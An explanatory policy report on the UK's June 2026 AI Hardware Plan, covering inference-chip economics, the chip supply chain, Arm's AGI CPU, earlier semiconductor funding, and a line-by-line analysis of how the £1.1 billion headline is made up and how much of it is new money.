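# The UK's £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan of June 2026

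## AI chips and the British chip industry in 2026

The *UK AI Hardware Plan*, a government policy paper published on 8 June 2026, sets out how the state will help British firms design, test, sell and scale AI chips. The government values the plan at over £1.1 billion, spread over innovation, skills, procurement and investment. The largest item by far is a £750 million supercomputer for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), Britain's set of public supercomputers for AI research.

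### Training, inference and the GPU

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine which word it produces next. Training sets these numbers and takes weeks on a supercomputer. Inference is running the finished model to answer each request, usually while a person waits. Ma and Patterson (2026) argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the cost of inference determines whether AI is economically viable, and they cite projections that yearly sales of inference chips will grow four- to sixfold over the next five to eight years. Both work at Google, which designs its own AI chips, so they know the problem first-hand and also have a commercial interest in it.

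Both jobs consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A computer's central processor (CPU) handles varied work well but performs relatively few operations at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), first developed to draw video-game images, performs thousands of multiplications at once. This also suits AI, and the GPU became the most common type of accelerator, meaning a chip that does AI arithmetic faster or with less energy than a general processor. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts GPUs at roughly 80% of accelerator revenue and cites a projection that Nvidia alone will hold 70–75% of the market through the decade. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of its fiscal year 2027, more than double the figure a year earlier.

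Part of the reason is flexibility. Chips take years to develop while models change within months, so buyers who cannot predict the next model are safest with hardware that will run almost anything. Specialised accelerators trade some of that flexibility for speed or economy, and Patel and Singh find that they are the better choice when the workload is large and stable. Google has made this approach work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Google held more AI compute at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, thanks to the TPU accelerators it designs in-house. But Google was its own first customer. Startups lack such a customer, and the British government hopes to fill that gap by buying chips itself.

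### Why inference leaves room for other chips

A model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole question at once. Like training, this involves a lot of arithmetic for each number fetched from memory, and GPUs do it well. During decode, the model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *A3C3* (2026), a paper on designing algorithms and accelerators together, explains that the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory again for every new token. Some newer models use only part of their weights for each token, but that part is still large.

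Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, occupies 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor. At the top speed Ma and Patterson list for each stack, the eight together deliver about 10,000 gigabytes a second. The chip must read all the weights for each token, which takes 14 milliseconds and limits a single conversation to around 70 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token is a multiplication and an addition per weight, or 140 billion operations, which a chip capable of a thousand trillion operations a second finishes in 0.14 milliseconds. By this rough calculation, its arithmetic units are idle 99% of the time.

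Operators recover much of this waste by batching, which means answering many users at once so that each weight, once fetched, serves all of them. Batching helps less with the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results that the model rereads at every step, because each conversation has its own cache. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for Llama 3 70B reaches about 43 gigabytes in a conversation of 128,000 tokens.

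Moving data also uses energy. The same review gives 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on them. These figures are for a chip generation well over a decade old, and they overstate the energy needed by an accelerator with modern memory. The power and speed that Ma and Patterson list for one stack of the newest HBM imply about 200 picojoules per 64 bits. Arithmetic now uses less energy too, so a large gap remains, but "a thousand times" is too high a figure to base a policy on. Data centres still use a lot of electricity, and the International Energy Agency, which Patel and Singh cite, projects that their worldwide use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030.

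Ma and Patterson find that between 2012 and 2022, the speed of 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia GPUs rose 80-fold, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. HBM also became about 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025. A chip designed for decode could therefore plausibly beat a GPU at that task by devoting its area and power to moving data instead of to arithmetic units that would sit idle.

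This is only plausible, because similar attempts have run into problems. Cerebras and Groq, two American chip startups, filled their processors with fast on-chip memory to avoid needing external memory, but language models soon outgrew it and both firms had to add external memory. Anyone designing an inference chip today is making a similar bet on what models will look like when the chip goes on sale. Patel and Singh expect no single successor to the GPU, and they judge that processors that compute with light are not yet ready for production at the largest scale. Both they and *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a paper on the next decade of AI hardware, favour heterogeneous systems, which combine several kinds of chip and give each the work it does best. The British supercomputer is planned as one.

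### One chip from design to server

The chip industry divides its work among many firms in many countries, and Britain is strong at one end of the supply chain and nearly absent from the other. One example of a chip made this way is the AGI CPU from Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs are in most of the world's smartphones. Arm (2026) announced it in March as the first data-centre processor of its own design. The chip coordinates accelerators and manages the movement of data among them. Although it is not an accelerator, it goes through the same stages as one.

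The chip supply chain begins with ready-made design blocks, called IP (intellectual property), because few firms design a whole chip from scratch. Firms license these blocks, typically paying a fee for access and a royalty on each chip they sell. The most important block is the core, which carries out a program's instructions. Arm is the largest company in this business, and its customers include Apple and Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *Arm breaks from its licensing-only model with first in-house chip*. That chip, the AGI CPU, contains up to 136 of Arm's own Neoverse V3 cores.

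Engineers then arrange the blocks, add their own circuits and test the complete design in simulation. Arm did this with Meta. Most of Britain's AI chip startups also work at this stage. They are fabless, meaning they design chips and pay another company to make them. The government names Fractile, OLIX, Lumai, Oriole Networks and Salience Labs among the country's leading young AI hardware companies. Some rely on conventional electronics and others on light.

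Chip designers need electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what a chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors and checks it for faults. Most of it comes from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and Germany's Siemens, and Britain has no comparable vendor. The licences are a serious expense for small companies, and the UK government says it will provide better access to EDA tools.

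Tape-out is when a chip's designer sends the finished layout to the manufacturer, so British design firms tape out chips too. It is expensive for a young company. If engineers find a mistake afterwards, the company has to correct the design, pay for another manufacturing run and accept months of delay. Software firms can fix a bad release overnight, which is one reason investors find them easier to finance.

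Chips are made in factories called fabs. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make other firms' designs, and the leading one is TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC makes Arm's AGI CPU with its 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm moves beyond IP with AGI CPU silicon*. ("3-nanometre" is a label for a generation of technology and no longer measures any part of the chip.) Britain has no fab that can make chips this advanced. Its specialist fabs, including large ones run by the multinationals Seagate and Vishay, serve other markets. The UK government acknowledges that leading-edge fabrication is concentrated abroad and that small firms struggle to get access to it.

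The next step is packaging, in which a contractor cuts the finished silicon wafer into individual chips and mounts each on a base that connects it to the rest of the system. For a typical AI accelerator, this includes the delicate work of fixing stacks of HBM next to the processor. TSMC and other Asian companies do most of the packaging, and the HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Britain has no HBM maker and no packaging company on that scale. HBM has been in short supply since 2025, and Patel and Singh report that the shortage should last at least until the end of 2027. A British company whose accelerator uses HBM has to compete with Nvidia for it.

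Finally, a manufacturer builds the packaged chip into a server and a data centre operator installs it. Most firms that build servers for the big cloud companies are Taiwanese, and Arm says leading server manufacturers have committed to the AGI CPU. Meta plans to run it alongside an accelerator of its own design. Epoch AI calculates that five buyers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Britain takes part mainly as a customer, though some of its startups are developing technology for the complete system. Oriole Networks makes optical networks for data centres, and Callosum, a London company, works on running AI models across a mixture of chip types.

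Bringing a processor to market takes time, even for a company with Arm's experience. Tom's Hardware wrote at the announcement that Arm had already shipped the processor. In July, *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028* (Wang, 2026) reported that Arm was preparing shipments for the end of 2026. By November, the company expected the first commercial deliveries between January and March 2027, according to a Chinese report on its results, *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (凤凰网, 2026).

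### Arm's place in the industry

Arm wants to sell chips itself because it earns little from each one its partners ship. In the quarter to the end of September 2026, it took in $773 million from licences and related income and $670 million from royalties. Its partners reported shipping more than 10 billion Arm-based chips in a quarter for the first time, so the average royalty was less than seven cents a chip. A server processor earns Arm far more than a cheap controller does, but Arm's total revenue was still about one seventy-fifth of what Nvidia took from data centres in its most recent quarter. *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes most of the growth to licensing deals rather than recurring royalties.

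Arm's position in data centres has improved quickly. According to Arm's own figures in the 凤凰网 report, the share of servers at the largest cloud companies that use Arm-based processors rose from 15% in 2024 to over 50% in 2025. The company hopes for up to $2 billion of revenue from the AGI CPU over its fiscal years 2027 and 2028. Arm will sell these chips but not make them, so for this product it has become a fabless firm like its customers. It risks competing with some of them.

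Arm is British by some measures but not others. Its headquarters are still in Cambridge, and the UK government calls it the country's most valuable company, but its shares trade on Nasdaq in New York. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, bought it in 2016. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, became vice chairman of SoftBank Group on 1 December 2026, as Hartware's *Arm CEO Rene Haas Affirms Long-Term Commitment to Lead Company’s Next Phase* (2026) had reported he would.

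### What the government counts as AI hardware

The UK government defines "AI hardware" as all the electronic and photonic components of AI systems, together with the ability to design, manufacture and integrate them. This is much broader than what most people would take the term to mean, which is accelerators and perhaps the servers around them. The government sorts these components and capabilities into four groups.

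Compute covers processors for training, inference and use "at the edge", meaning inside devices such as cars or cameras rather than in data centres. It includes CPUs, GPUs and specialised accelerators, as well as experimental machines such as quantum computers and neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate nerve cells. The next group, photonic links and data movement, also includes memory and data storage. Photonic links carry data between chips, boards and racks as light, which can be faster and use less energy than electrical wiring.

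Sensing covers cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and other sensors that supply data to AI systems, especially in robots and autonomous vehicles. Power and energy systems convert electricity for the chips and help manage their heat. In this category, the government singles out silicon carbide and gallium nitride devices, which waste less power during conversion than ordinary silicon ones.

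This broad definition suits Britain, whose specialist manufacturers are strongest in photonics and in compound semiconductors such as silicon carbide and gallium nitride. It lets the government treat these manufacturers as part of the AI industry even though they don't make processors. It also makes the industry's boundary unclear. A silicon carbide switch works as well in an electric car as in a data centre, so whether its maker counts as an AI hardware company depends on who buys the switch. Estimates of the industry's size will therefore vary with which companies are counted.

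## What the government had promised before June 2026

In 2023 the government chose chip design and compound semiconductors as the British specialities it would back. Over the next three years, before the AI Hardware Plan, it gave chip companies modest sums and committed far more to public computing power for AI research. At first it gave little weight to who designed the chips for that computing programme.

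### The semiconductor strategy of 2023

In November 2022, a committee of MPs reported that the government had "overlooked" the chip industry. Officials had been working on a strategy for about two years, but the government replied to the MPs without producing one. The committee's chair, Darren Jones, called the inaction an "act of national self-harm", according to Tech Monitor.

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government finally published its *National semiconductor strategy* on 19 May 2023. Ministers set out a 20-year vision and promised up to £200 million for 2023–25 and up to £1 billion over a decade. The £1 billion includes the £200 million, according to Computing's *UK commits £1 billion to chip development*. They planned to fund research and training and to help young firms with things they struggle to afford alone, such as design software and prototypes. They also wanted industry to prepare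 for chip shortages, and intended to use their existing powers to screen foreign takeovers for national security risks.

The government decided against subsidising fabs to rival those of East Asia, because companies had told it that Britain had better prospects in other parts of the industry. Computing compares the £1 billion with $52 billion in the United States and €43 billion in the European Union, and UKTN (2024) mentions a $19 billion package in South Korea. Some of the gap arises because the American and European programmes pay for fabs, the most expensive part of the industry. Even so, up to £1 billion over ten years is at most £100 million a year on average for the whole British sector.

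John Goodacre, a professor of computer architectures at the University of Manchester, thinks the government picked the right specialities but has been too slow to fund them. In *Britain's chip strategy*, Goodacre (2026) also asks for a national fab to make 65- to 28-nanometre chips, which the government's strategy left out. These chips are far from the leading edge, but he says they are the ones British businesses and university researchers mostly use. Universities like his would benefit from much of the spending he recommends, but he has a good case that funding has been too slow.

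The government announced a national Semiconductor Institute in May 2024, a year into the strategy. In March 2025 a minister, Clark, was still answering a parliamentary question about its timetable, budget and size (*Semiconductors*, 2025). In June 2025 the institute received up to £19 million and was renamed the UK Semiconductor Centre (Flaherty, *UK tech boost from industrial strategy*). By June 2026 it had opened a headquarters in London.

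The government does not appear to have published a total for its spending under the strategy, even for the £200 million due by 2025. In October 2025 ministers were asked in a parliamentary question whether they had discussed the strategy's funding with the Treasury. The technology minister, Narayan (2025), replied in *Semiconductors* with a list of commitments from that summer's industrial strategy. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the £1 billion has reached the industry, or whether later promises count towards it.

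### Computing power and chips in 2025

Labour won the July 2024 election and asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to write a plan for AI. Clifford chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state body that funds high-risk research. The UK government published the resulting *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on 13 January 2025. It made 50 recommendations, including expanding the AIRR at least 20-fold by 2030.

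Ministers accepted the 20-fold expansion of the AIRR the same day, in the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), but did not yet say what it would cost. They promised to start on a new supercomputing facility that would double the AIRR's capacity, and to set up a unit to support British AI companies. Clifford had also asked for a long-term infrastructure plan backed by ten years of investment. The government agreed, but promised only a ten-year roadmap, due in spring 2025. None of Clifford's six recommendations on infrastructure covered who should design the chips.

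Chip companies got their own commitments in June 2025, as part of the industrial strategy. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* contains four main sums for semiconductors:

- up to £19 million for the UK Semiconductor Centre, which is meant to coordinate the industry and plan its research and infrastructure
- £25 million for two university-led centres that help bring research to market, one in neuromorphic chips and one in combining different kinds of chip in a single system
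- up to £5 million to begin a programme that gives chip designers access to tools and expertise
- £35 million for skills, including bursaries for students.

Together they come to at most £84 million. Flaherty also reports £24 million to promote CHERI, a processor technology that protects memory against common kinds of attack. In September the government added £10 million for up to 40 British chip businesses.

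Small programmes like these are fairly quick to start. In the one-year update to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), ministers reported that University College London and Sheffield were leading the two new research centres, that the design programme was running as a pilot and that 300 undergraduates had received bursaries. They also partly credited the skills programme for a 14% rise in enrolments in electronic and electrical engineering between 2024 and 2025. Most of that rise probably had other causes, since the programme was in its first year and had awarded only 300 bursaries.

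In the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published that July, ministers committed up to £2 billion to computing by 2030. Over £1 billion of this was for the AIRR, whose capacity was to grow 20-fold, from 21 to 420 exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. British AI computing capacity had been 2 exaFLOPS in 2024, according to the infographic for the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), so a 20-fold increase from that level would have reached only 40.

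The roadmap contains two separate sums of £750 million. One, confirmed in the 2025 Spending Review, is for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh that will replace ARCHER2 and serve all the sciences. Much of its work will be simulation. The other is for the AIRR. Ministers provisionally planned to spend about £250 million on AI computing in the first phase, from 2025, and about £750 million on further AIRR expansion from 2027. They expected annual spending on the AIRR to pass £300 million in 2029. The AIRR supercomputer in the AI Hardware Plan has the same £750 million price as that second phase.

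Ministers also began to link their plans for public computing to British chips. They said they would reserve part of the AIRR for new kinds of hardware and let companies test their products at national supercomputing centres. The most successful would then move to AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier for data centres to get power and planning permission.

A startup can fail to win a public contract because the buyer wrote the requirements with established products in mind. To avoid this, the public research funder UKRI was to assemble a library of real research workloads for comparing machines, so that an unusual chip could compete on how well it did the work. Ministers also imagined a Growth Zone running entirely on British-designed technology, from chips to software.

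All this offered startups a route to a sale, but the roadmap set aside no specific amount for buying their chips. The government first set an amount in November 2025, when it allocated up to £100 million for an Advance Market Commitment (AMC), a binding promise to buy a product not yet on the market if it meets a set specification.

### The sales of Graphcore and Alphawave

By then, two of the best-known British chip companies had found foreign buyers. *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* (Stan, 2026) presents the government's later interest in becoming a customer as a response to those losses.

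Graphcore, a Bristol company that started in 2016, designed an accelerator with a large amount of memory on the chip itself, much as Cerebras and Groq did. Investors valued it at about $2.8 billion at the end of 2020, but its sales never came close to justifying that. In 2022 it had revenue of $2.7 million and a loss of about $205 million, and it needed new capital to continue. SoftBank, which already controlled Arm, announced in July 2024 that it had bought the company. SoftBank did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at around $600 million, less than the roughly $700 million investors had contributed.

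Graphcore lacked a large, reliable customer of the kind Google's TPU had from the start, and had to persuade other companies to move their software away from Nvidia. Orders from the British government might have helped it survive longer and shown other buyers that the chip worked, but they would not have fixed the technical problem that language models were outgrowing on-chip memory. Graphcore kept its name and its Bristol headquarters after the sale, so Britain did not immediately lose the company's engineers. But the country lost the chance of an independent competitor to Nvidia, and an owner in Tokyo now decides the company's future.

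Alphawave, a London-based company, designs circuits that move data quickly between chips, which are becoming more valuable as AI systems grow. It had paying customers and revenue of about $300 million in 2024, but its share price had fallen well below the 410 pence at which it listed in London in 2021. In June 2025 the American chipmaker Qualcomm offered 183 pence a share, nearly double the price before its interest became public. The deal valued Alphawave at about $2.4 billion including debt, and Qualcomm completed it in December 2025.

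A promise to buy chips would probably have done little to keep Alphawave independent. Its shareholders accepted a price that the London market had not been offering, so the company would have needed investors who valued it more highly. The government did not use its takeover powers to stop either sale. Blocking the sales might have led founders and early investors to put less money into British startups, because they often count on selling to a larger company.

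Goodacre recalls that, before these two deals, much larger businesses had already absorbed specialist British companies that licensed chip designs. Arm, which SoftBank had owned for years by then, accounted for about 25% of British semiconductor revenue in 2022, according to the Digital and Technologies Sector Plan.

### Kendall's case for sovereignty

On 28 April 2026, Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, made the political case for a hardware plan at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) argued that rivalry between states and the development of AI were driving each other. Navies and railways had once made countries powerful, and she expected AI to do the same, economically and militarily. A country without influence over the technology, she said, would have to accept others' decisions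 about it.

Kendall described sovereignty as reducing excessive dependence in areas of national priority, and said Britain would keep using the best foreign technology and welcoming foreign investment. She wanted the government to back more British AI companies and work more closely with other "middle power" countries, while keeping its close relationship with the United States. Ministers had already launched the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund to invest in British companies.

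Ministers had already rejected isolation in the Compute Roadmap, which said that sovereignty did not mean self-sufficiency and emphasised having computers on British soil that the government could direct to its own priorities. Kendall put more weight on leverage. She wanted Britain to supply something that other countries would find hard to replace, so that they would depend on Britain too. The press release for her speech, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, describes the aim as a few specialities "so crucial that we can never be cut out".

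This is a more realistic goal than self-sufficiency for a country without a leading-edge fab, but it is still hard to achieve. A supplier has leverage only if its customers cannot easily switch to another. Arm comes closest to that position, but its controlling shareholder is Japanese. The startups Kendall named, such as Fractile and Lumai, would have to become very successful before anyone depended on them, and they would have to remain British-owned.

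As evidence of dependence, Kendall said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI compute, up from around 60% a year earlier. She named no source, but the numbers most likely come from Epoch AI, which estimated the share at 63% in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. In its newsletter, Epoch AI gave rougher figures, with the share rising from about 60% at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds. Kendall's 70% figure is therefore sound, but by Epoch AI's figures the increase took nearly two years, not one.

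The estimate also measures ownership, which is only one kind of control. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), published three weeks before the speech, explains that the group divides chip sales among owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. All the owners except Meta rent part of their capacity to others, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

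Concentrated ownership is still a risk for a British company that rents computing power, because a handful of American firms can set the prices it pays or refuse it service. But new British chips would not necessarily reduce that risk. If Fractile sold its accelerators to Microsoft, Microsoft's share of the world's compute would go up. Nvidia's share of the accelerator market would have been better evidence for a hardware plan, because a new chip designer could reduce dependence on Nvidia.

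Kendall's argument for chips was mainly commercial. She said that the market was growing by 30% a year, that different AI tasks increasingly needed different hardware, and that Britain could aim for 5% of sales. She dismissed as "defeatism" the view that the United States and China had already won. She pointed to ARIA's £50 million test laboratory for new AI hardware as a start. She also promised to launch an AI Hardware Plan at London Tech Week in June, but did not say how much money it would have.

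## How the £1.1 billion adds up

Kendall gave a figure for the plan at London Tech Week on 8 June. The UK government described it as "over £1.1 billion of targeted public and private investment" and listed what the money would pay for, but did not show how the items added up. The five items that have a stated amount and do not overlap add up to £1,118 million. This total is calculated from the plan's figures and is not official.

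### The five items

| Item | Amount | Share of total | Smaller sums inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer for the AIRR | £750m | 67.1% | £400m for specialised chips, made up of the £150m AMC and a later £250m purchase |
| Venture fund for hardware startups | up to £150m | 13.4% | none |
| AI hardware innovation | £120m | 10.7% | at least £20m for the Scaling Inference Lab, where companies test new AI hardware |
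| Skills | £80m | 7.2% | £48m for the semiconductor skills programme, £20m for PhD students, £12m for a doctoral training centre in chip design |
| Hardware security research | £18m | 1.6% | none |
| **Total** | **£1,118m** | **100%** | |

The supercomputer accounts for two-thirds of the money. Innovation and security, which the government lists under the same heading, get about 12% between them.

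Some of this money is easy to count more than once. The AMC's £150 million appears on its own and is also part of both the £400 million for specialised chips and the £750 million for the supercomputer. Adding up every amount under the plan's four headings, except the Sovereign AI Fund and sums from earlier years, gives just over £2 billion.

The UK government's press release *A decisive shift to power British AI* (2026) announces £120 million for a new AI Hardware Innovation Programme, including at least £20 million for the Scaling Inference Lab. That leaves at most £100 million for the programme's grants, prototypes and joint research.

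The plan's five items total £1.118 billion, including "up to" £150 million for a venture fund from the British Business Bank, the state-owned bank that invests in smaller firms. In June the bank had not yet finished its due diligence or legal negotiations with Playground Global, the Silicon Valley investor that will lead the fund. The other four items come to £968 million, so the plan will fall short of £1.1 billion if the bank commits less than £132 million.

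The phrase "public and private investment" is puzzling, because all five items appear to be public money and together they exceed £1.1 billion. Any money Playground Global raises from other backers should therefore be on top of the £1.1 billion.

### What the money buys

The government divides the plan's £1,118 million by type of support into innovation, skills, procurement and investment. Grouping the money by what it buys makes it easier to see how much could reach chip companies.

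| What the money buys | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: making chips | no item of its own | 0% |
| Design: developing, securing and testing new hardware | £138m | 12.3% |
| Training: students and researchers | £80m | 7.2% |
| Specialised chips for the supercomputer | £400m | 35.8% |
| Research computing: the rest of the supercomputer | £350m | 31.3% |
| Startups: stakes in young companies | up to £150m | 13.4% |

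The plan does not break down the £350 million. A computer of this size also needs general-purpose processors, a network, storage and a site to house it. Officials said the machine would combine "proven and next-generation processors", and most proven AI processors come from Nvidia. So some of the money in a plan to back British chip firms will probably go to Nvidia or one of its American rivals.

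Even if British companies won all £400 million of the specialised chip purchases, nearly a third of the £1.1 billion would still pay for other parts of a public computer. That third would mainly benefit the researchers and startups that will use the machine. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) therefore overstated the support for the chip industry when it described the government as pumping £1.1 billion into it.

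British companies are not guaranteed any of the £400 million either. Raconteur pointed out in June that ministers said only that they "want" British-designed chips in the system. All three winners in the first purchase, the AMC contracts in December, are British. Raconteur found no mention of any advantage for British bidders in the £250 million purchase.

The plan allocates no specific sum to fabrication, although the government's definition of AI hardware includes manufacturing. A network of manufacturing and foundry partners and a refocused Semiconductor Catapult (a government-backed technology centre) could help companies get chips made, but the government attached no sum to either. This is consistent with the 2023 strategy, in which ministers declined to subsidise large chip factories.

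Some of the money will still go to chip manufacturers. A fabless company has to pay a foundry to make its chips, so part of the price of every chip the government buys covers fabrication. For the most advanced chips, that payment goes abroad. Companies that receive innovation grants may also spend part of them on prototype runs. Nobody can calculate these amounts from the plan, but British design firms will keep less than the value of the contracts they win.

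### New money and old money

The government was most open about skills funding, saying that £45 million of the £80 million was new. The other £35 million matches the amount ministers had promised for semiconductor skills in the industrial strategy a year earlier. Of the new money, £20 million is for PhD students and £12 million is for the doctoral training centre. The remaining £13 million raises the existing semiconductor skills programme from £35 million to £48 million.

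Without the old £35 million, the five items would come to £1,083 million. The government could still have rounded that to £1.1 billion, but it could not have described the total as "over £1.1 billion".

The supercomputer matters far more. The press release lists it as "New £750 million for a national AI supercomputer", but the £750 million for this new machine is almost certainly not new money.

Starmer had promised an extra £1 billion for AI computing in June 2025, at the previous London Tech Week. The UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* mentions this promise alongside the separate sum for Edinburgh. According to a ministerial answer from October 2025, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, both were funded in that year's Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. The supercomputer's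 price matches the amount ministers had provisionally set aside for expanding the AIRR from 2027.

The overall budget also stayed the same. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in April that the government was investing up to £2 billion in public computing until 2030, for Edinburgh and the AIRR together. If the £750 million had been extra, that total would have risen to up to £2.75 billion in June, and the AIRR's share from over £1 billion to over £1.75 billion. Ministers would surely have announced such an increase, but in the plan they repeated the "over £1 billion" figure for the AIRR.

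The best evidence came three days after the launch from Emran Mian, then the most senior civil servant at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which wrote the plan. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Investment in research infrastructure* (2026), he told MPs that the plan covered research infrastructure that the department was "funded to deliver" in the current spending review period. He identified this infrastructure as the AIRR and gave its budget as over £1 billion. The government does not appear to have said outright which budget will pay for the supercomputer, so this remains an inference, but all the evidence supports it.

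Mian also said that in the past the department would have been "relatively agnostic" about whose chips went into such a machine, and would probably have bought them from one or two American companies. Now, he said, it wanted a system that could take several kinds of chip, so that British companies would have a chance to sell to it.

Chip companies gain from this even if the Treasury has not added any money. Before June, ministers had set aside only the AMC's £100 million for buying novel chips. They raised the AMC to £150 million and added a second purchase of £250 million, so companies can now compete for £300 million more. This money comes from the supercomputer's budget, so the increase did not raise the plan's total and left less for the rest of the machine.

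Taking away the £750 million and the old £35 million leaves £333 million that was new in June, or about 30% of the headline:

- £120 million for hardware innovation
- £18 million for hardware security
- £45 million for skills
- up to £150 million for the venture fund.

Without the fund, the new money is £183 million, about a sixth of the £1.1 billion headline figure. That is more than twice the £84 million ministers had promised for semiconductors in June 2025, so the plan was still a substantial increase for the industry.

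Even this £183 million may be new money for the chip industry but not extra government spending. The Public Accounts Committee's chair put DSIT's research budget for 2025–26 at £13.9 billion, so the department could have raised the sum by diverting about 1% of one year's budget from other work. UKRI, which is helping to design the innovation programme, is funded from the same budget. The government called the security programme and the doctoral centre "new", but new programmes can be funded without extra money from the Treasury.

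### Spending and investment

The government's £1.1 billion total combines the venture fund, which is an investment, with £968 million of spending that the state will not get back. That spending will buy a supercomputer, pay for research and support students. The supercomputer will be a public asset, but AI hardware goes out of date within a few years.

The British Business Bank's £150 million is an investment in a fund that will own shares in startups. The bank could make a profit if those companies do well, or lose everything if they fail. Venture funds usually take around ten years to sell their holdings, so nobody will know the real cost for years.

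This makes £1,118 million a poor estimate of what the plan will cost taxpayers. If the £150 million fund broke even, the cost would fall to £968 million, before allowing for the years the money was tied up. The £150 million is also an uncertain measure of support, because startups have to give up part of their ownership to receive it, which they don't have to do for a grant or a sale.

### Money outside the total

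The £500 million Sovereign AI Fund causes the most confusion, because the government lists it among the plan's investment measures but does not count it in the £1.1 billion. A minister added the two together in the Lords on 16 June to reach £1.6 billion for "sovereign AI capabilities", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kendall named them separately in July when MPs asked about her achievements, as recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

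The Sovereign AI Fund can invest in any kind of British AI company, though the government says it is giving priority to computing, so it would be wrong to count all £500 million as support for chips. The minister in the Lords said the £500 million was going directly into British AI firms. *Sovereign AI Fund* (Narayan, 2026) describes the fund more broadly, as combining share purchases with research funding and access to public computers. That access uses AIRR machines, which have their own budget. In June the government said it would double the AIRR computing available to companies the fund backs.

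The Edinburgh supercomputer costs £750 million, the same as the AIRR machine, but the government says it is "in addition to" the £1.1 billion. Together, the two machines account for up to £1.5 billion of the £2 billion that ministers have promised for public computing.

The government also describes the National Cloud Infrastructure Programme in the plan as worth several billion pounds, and says it will give British hardware companies opportunities to have their technology installed in cloud data centres. Even a tenth of a £2 billion programme would be worth more than the AMC. But the plan reserves no share of the programme for British hardware, so for now it is only a possible market.

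The total also excludes some smaller support. ARIA had put £50 million into the Scaling Inference Lab before the plan added £20 million. UK Export Finance, the government's export credit agency, can help chip companies finance overseas orders, but the plan gives no amount for this.

Private spending on data centres is much larger. The government reports £28 billion of confirmed private investment in AI Growth Zones, about 25 times the whole plan. It expects companies that prove their chips in public machines to then sell to data centres like these. British chip designers will get none of that money unless the data centres' owners choose their products over Nvidia's.

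### The change of government

Starmer's government had six weeks to carry out the plan before Andy Burnham replaced him as prime minister in July. Burnham abolished DSIT, which eliminated Kendall's job, as Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reported. Jonathan Reynolds became secretary of state at an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST).

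Burnham divided DSIT's work among three departments. According to *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models. DBIST got science and innovation, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport got telecoms and online safety. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce in a new office at the centre of government to lead overall strategy.

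This left it unclear who was responsible for the AI Hardware Plan, which combines AI strategy, innovation policy and public computing, and which budgets would move. In a *Letter to the Secretary of State* (2026) dated 22 July, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee asked DBIST for details of the budget transfers. The same day, peers pressed the new government to clarify its funding for AI and science, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026). *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, had also written to ministers for answers.

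MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) summarises a September letter in which ministers said that the Cabinet Office was responsible for overall AI strategy, while the business department kept AI growth, innovation and infrastructure. More than seven weeks after breaking up the tech ministry, the government had still not settled which departments would handle a few policy areas. It expected to finish by the end of the month.

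Under this division, most of the plan's money appears to belong to DBIST, because the supercomputer is infrastructure and the hardware programme is innovation. DBIST also oversees ARIA, as its minister McDonald (2026) confirmed in a letter to Onwurah. The Cabinet Office says DBIST will have stronger links to the British Business Bank. DBIST has also gained the Investment Security Unit, which screens foreign takeovers, so the department that supports chip startups will also handle any future case like Graphcore's.

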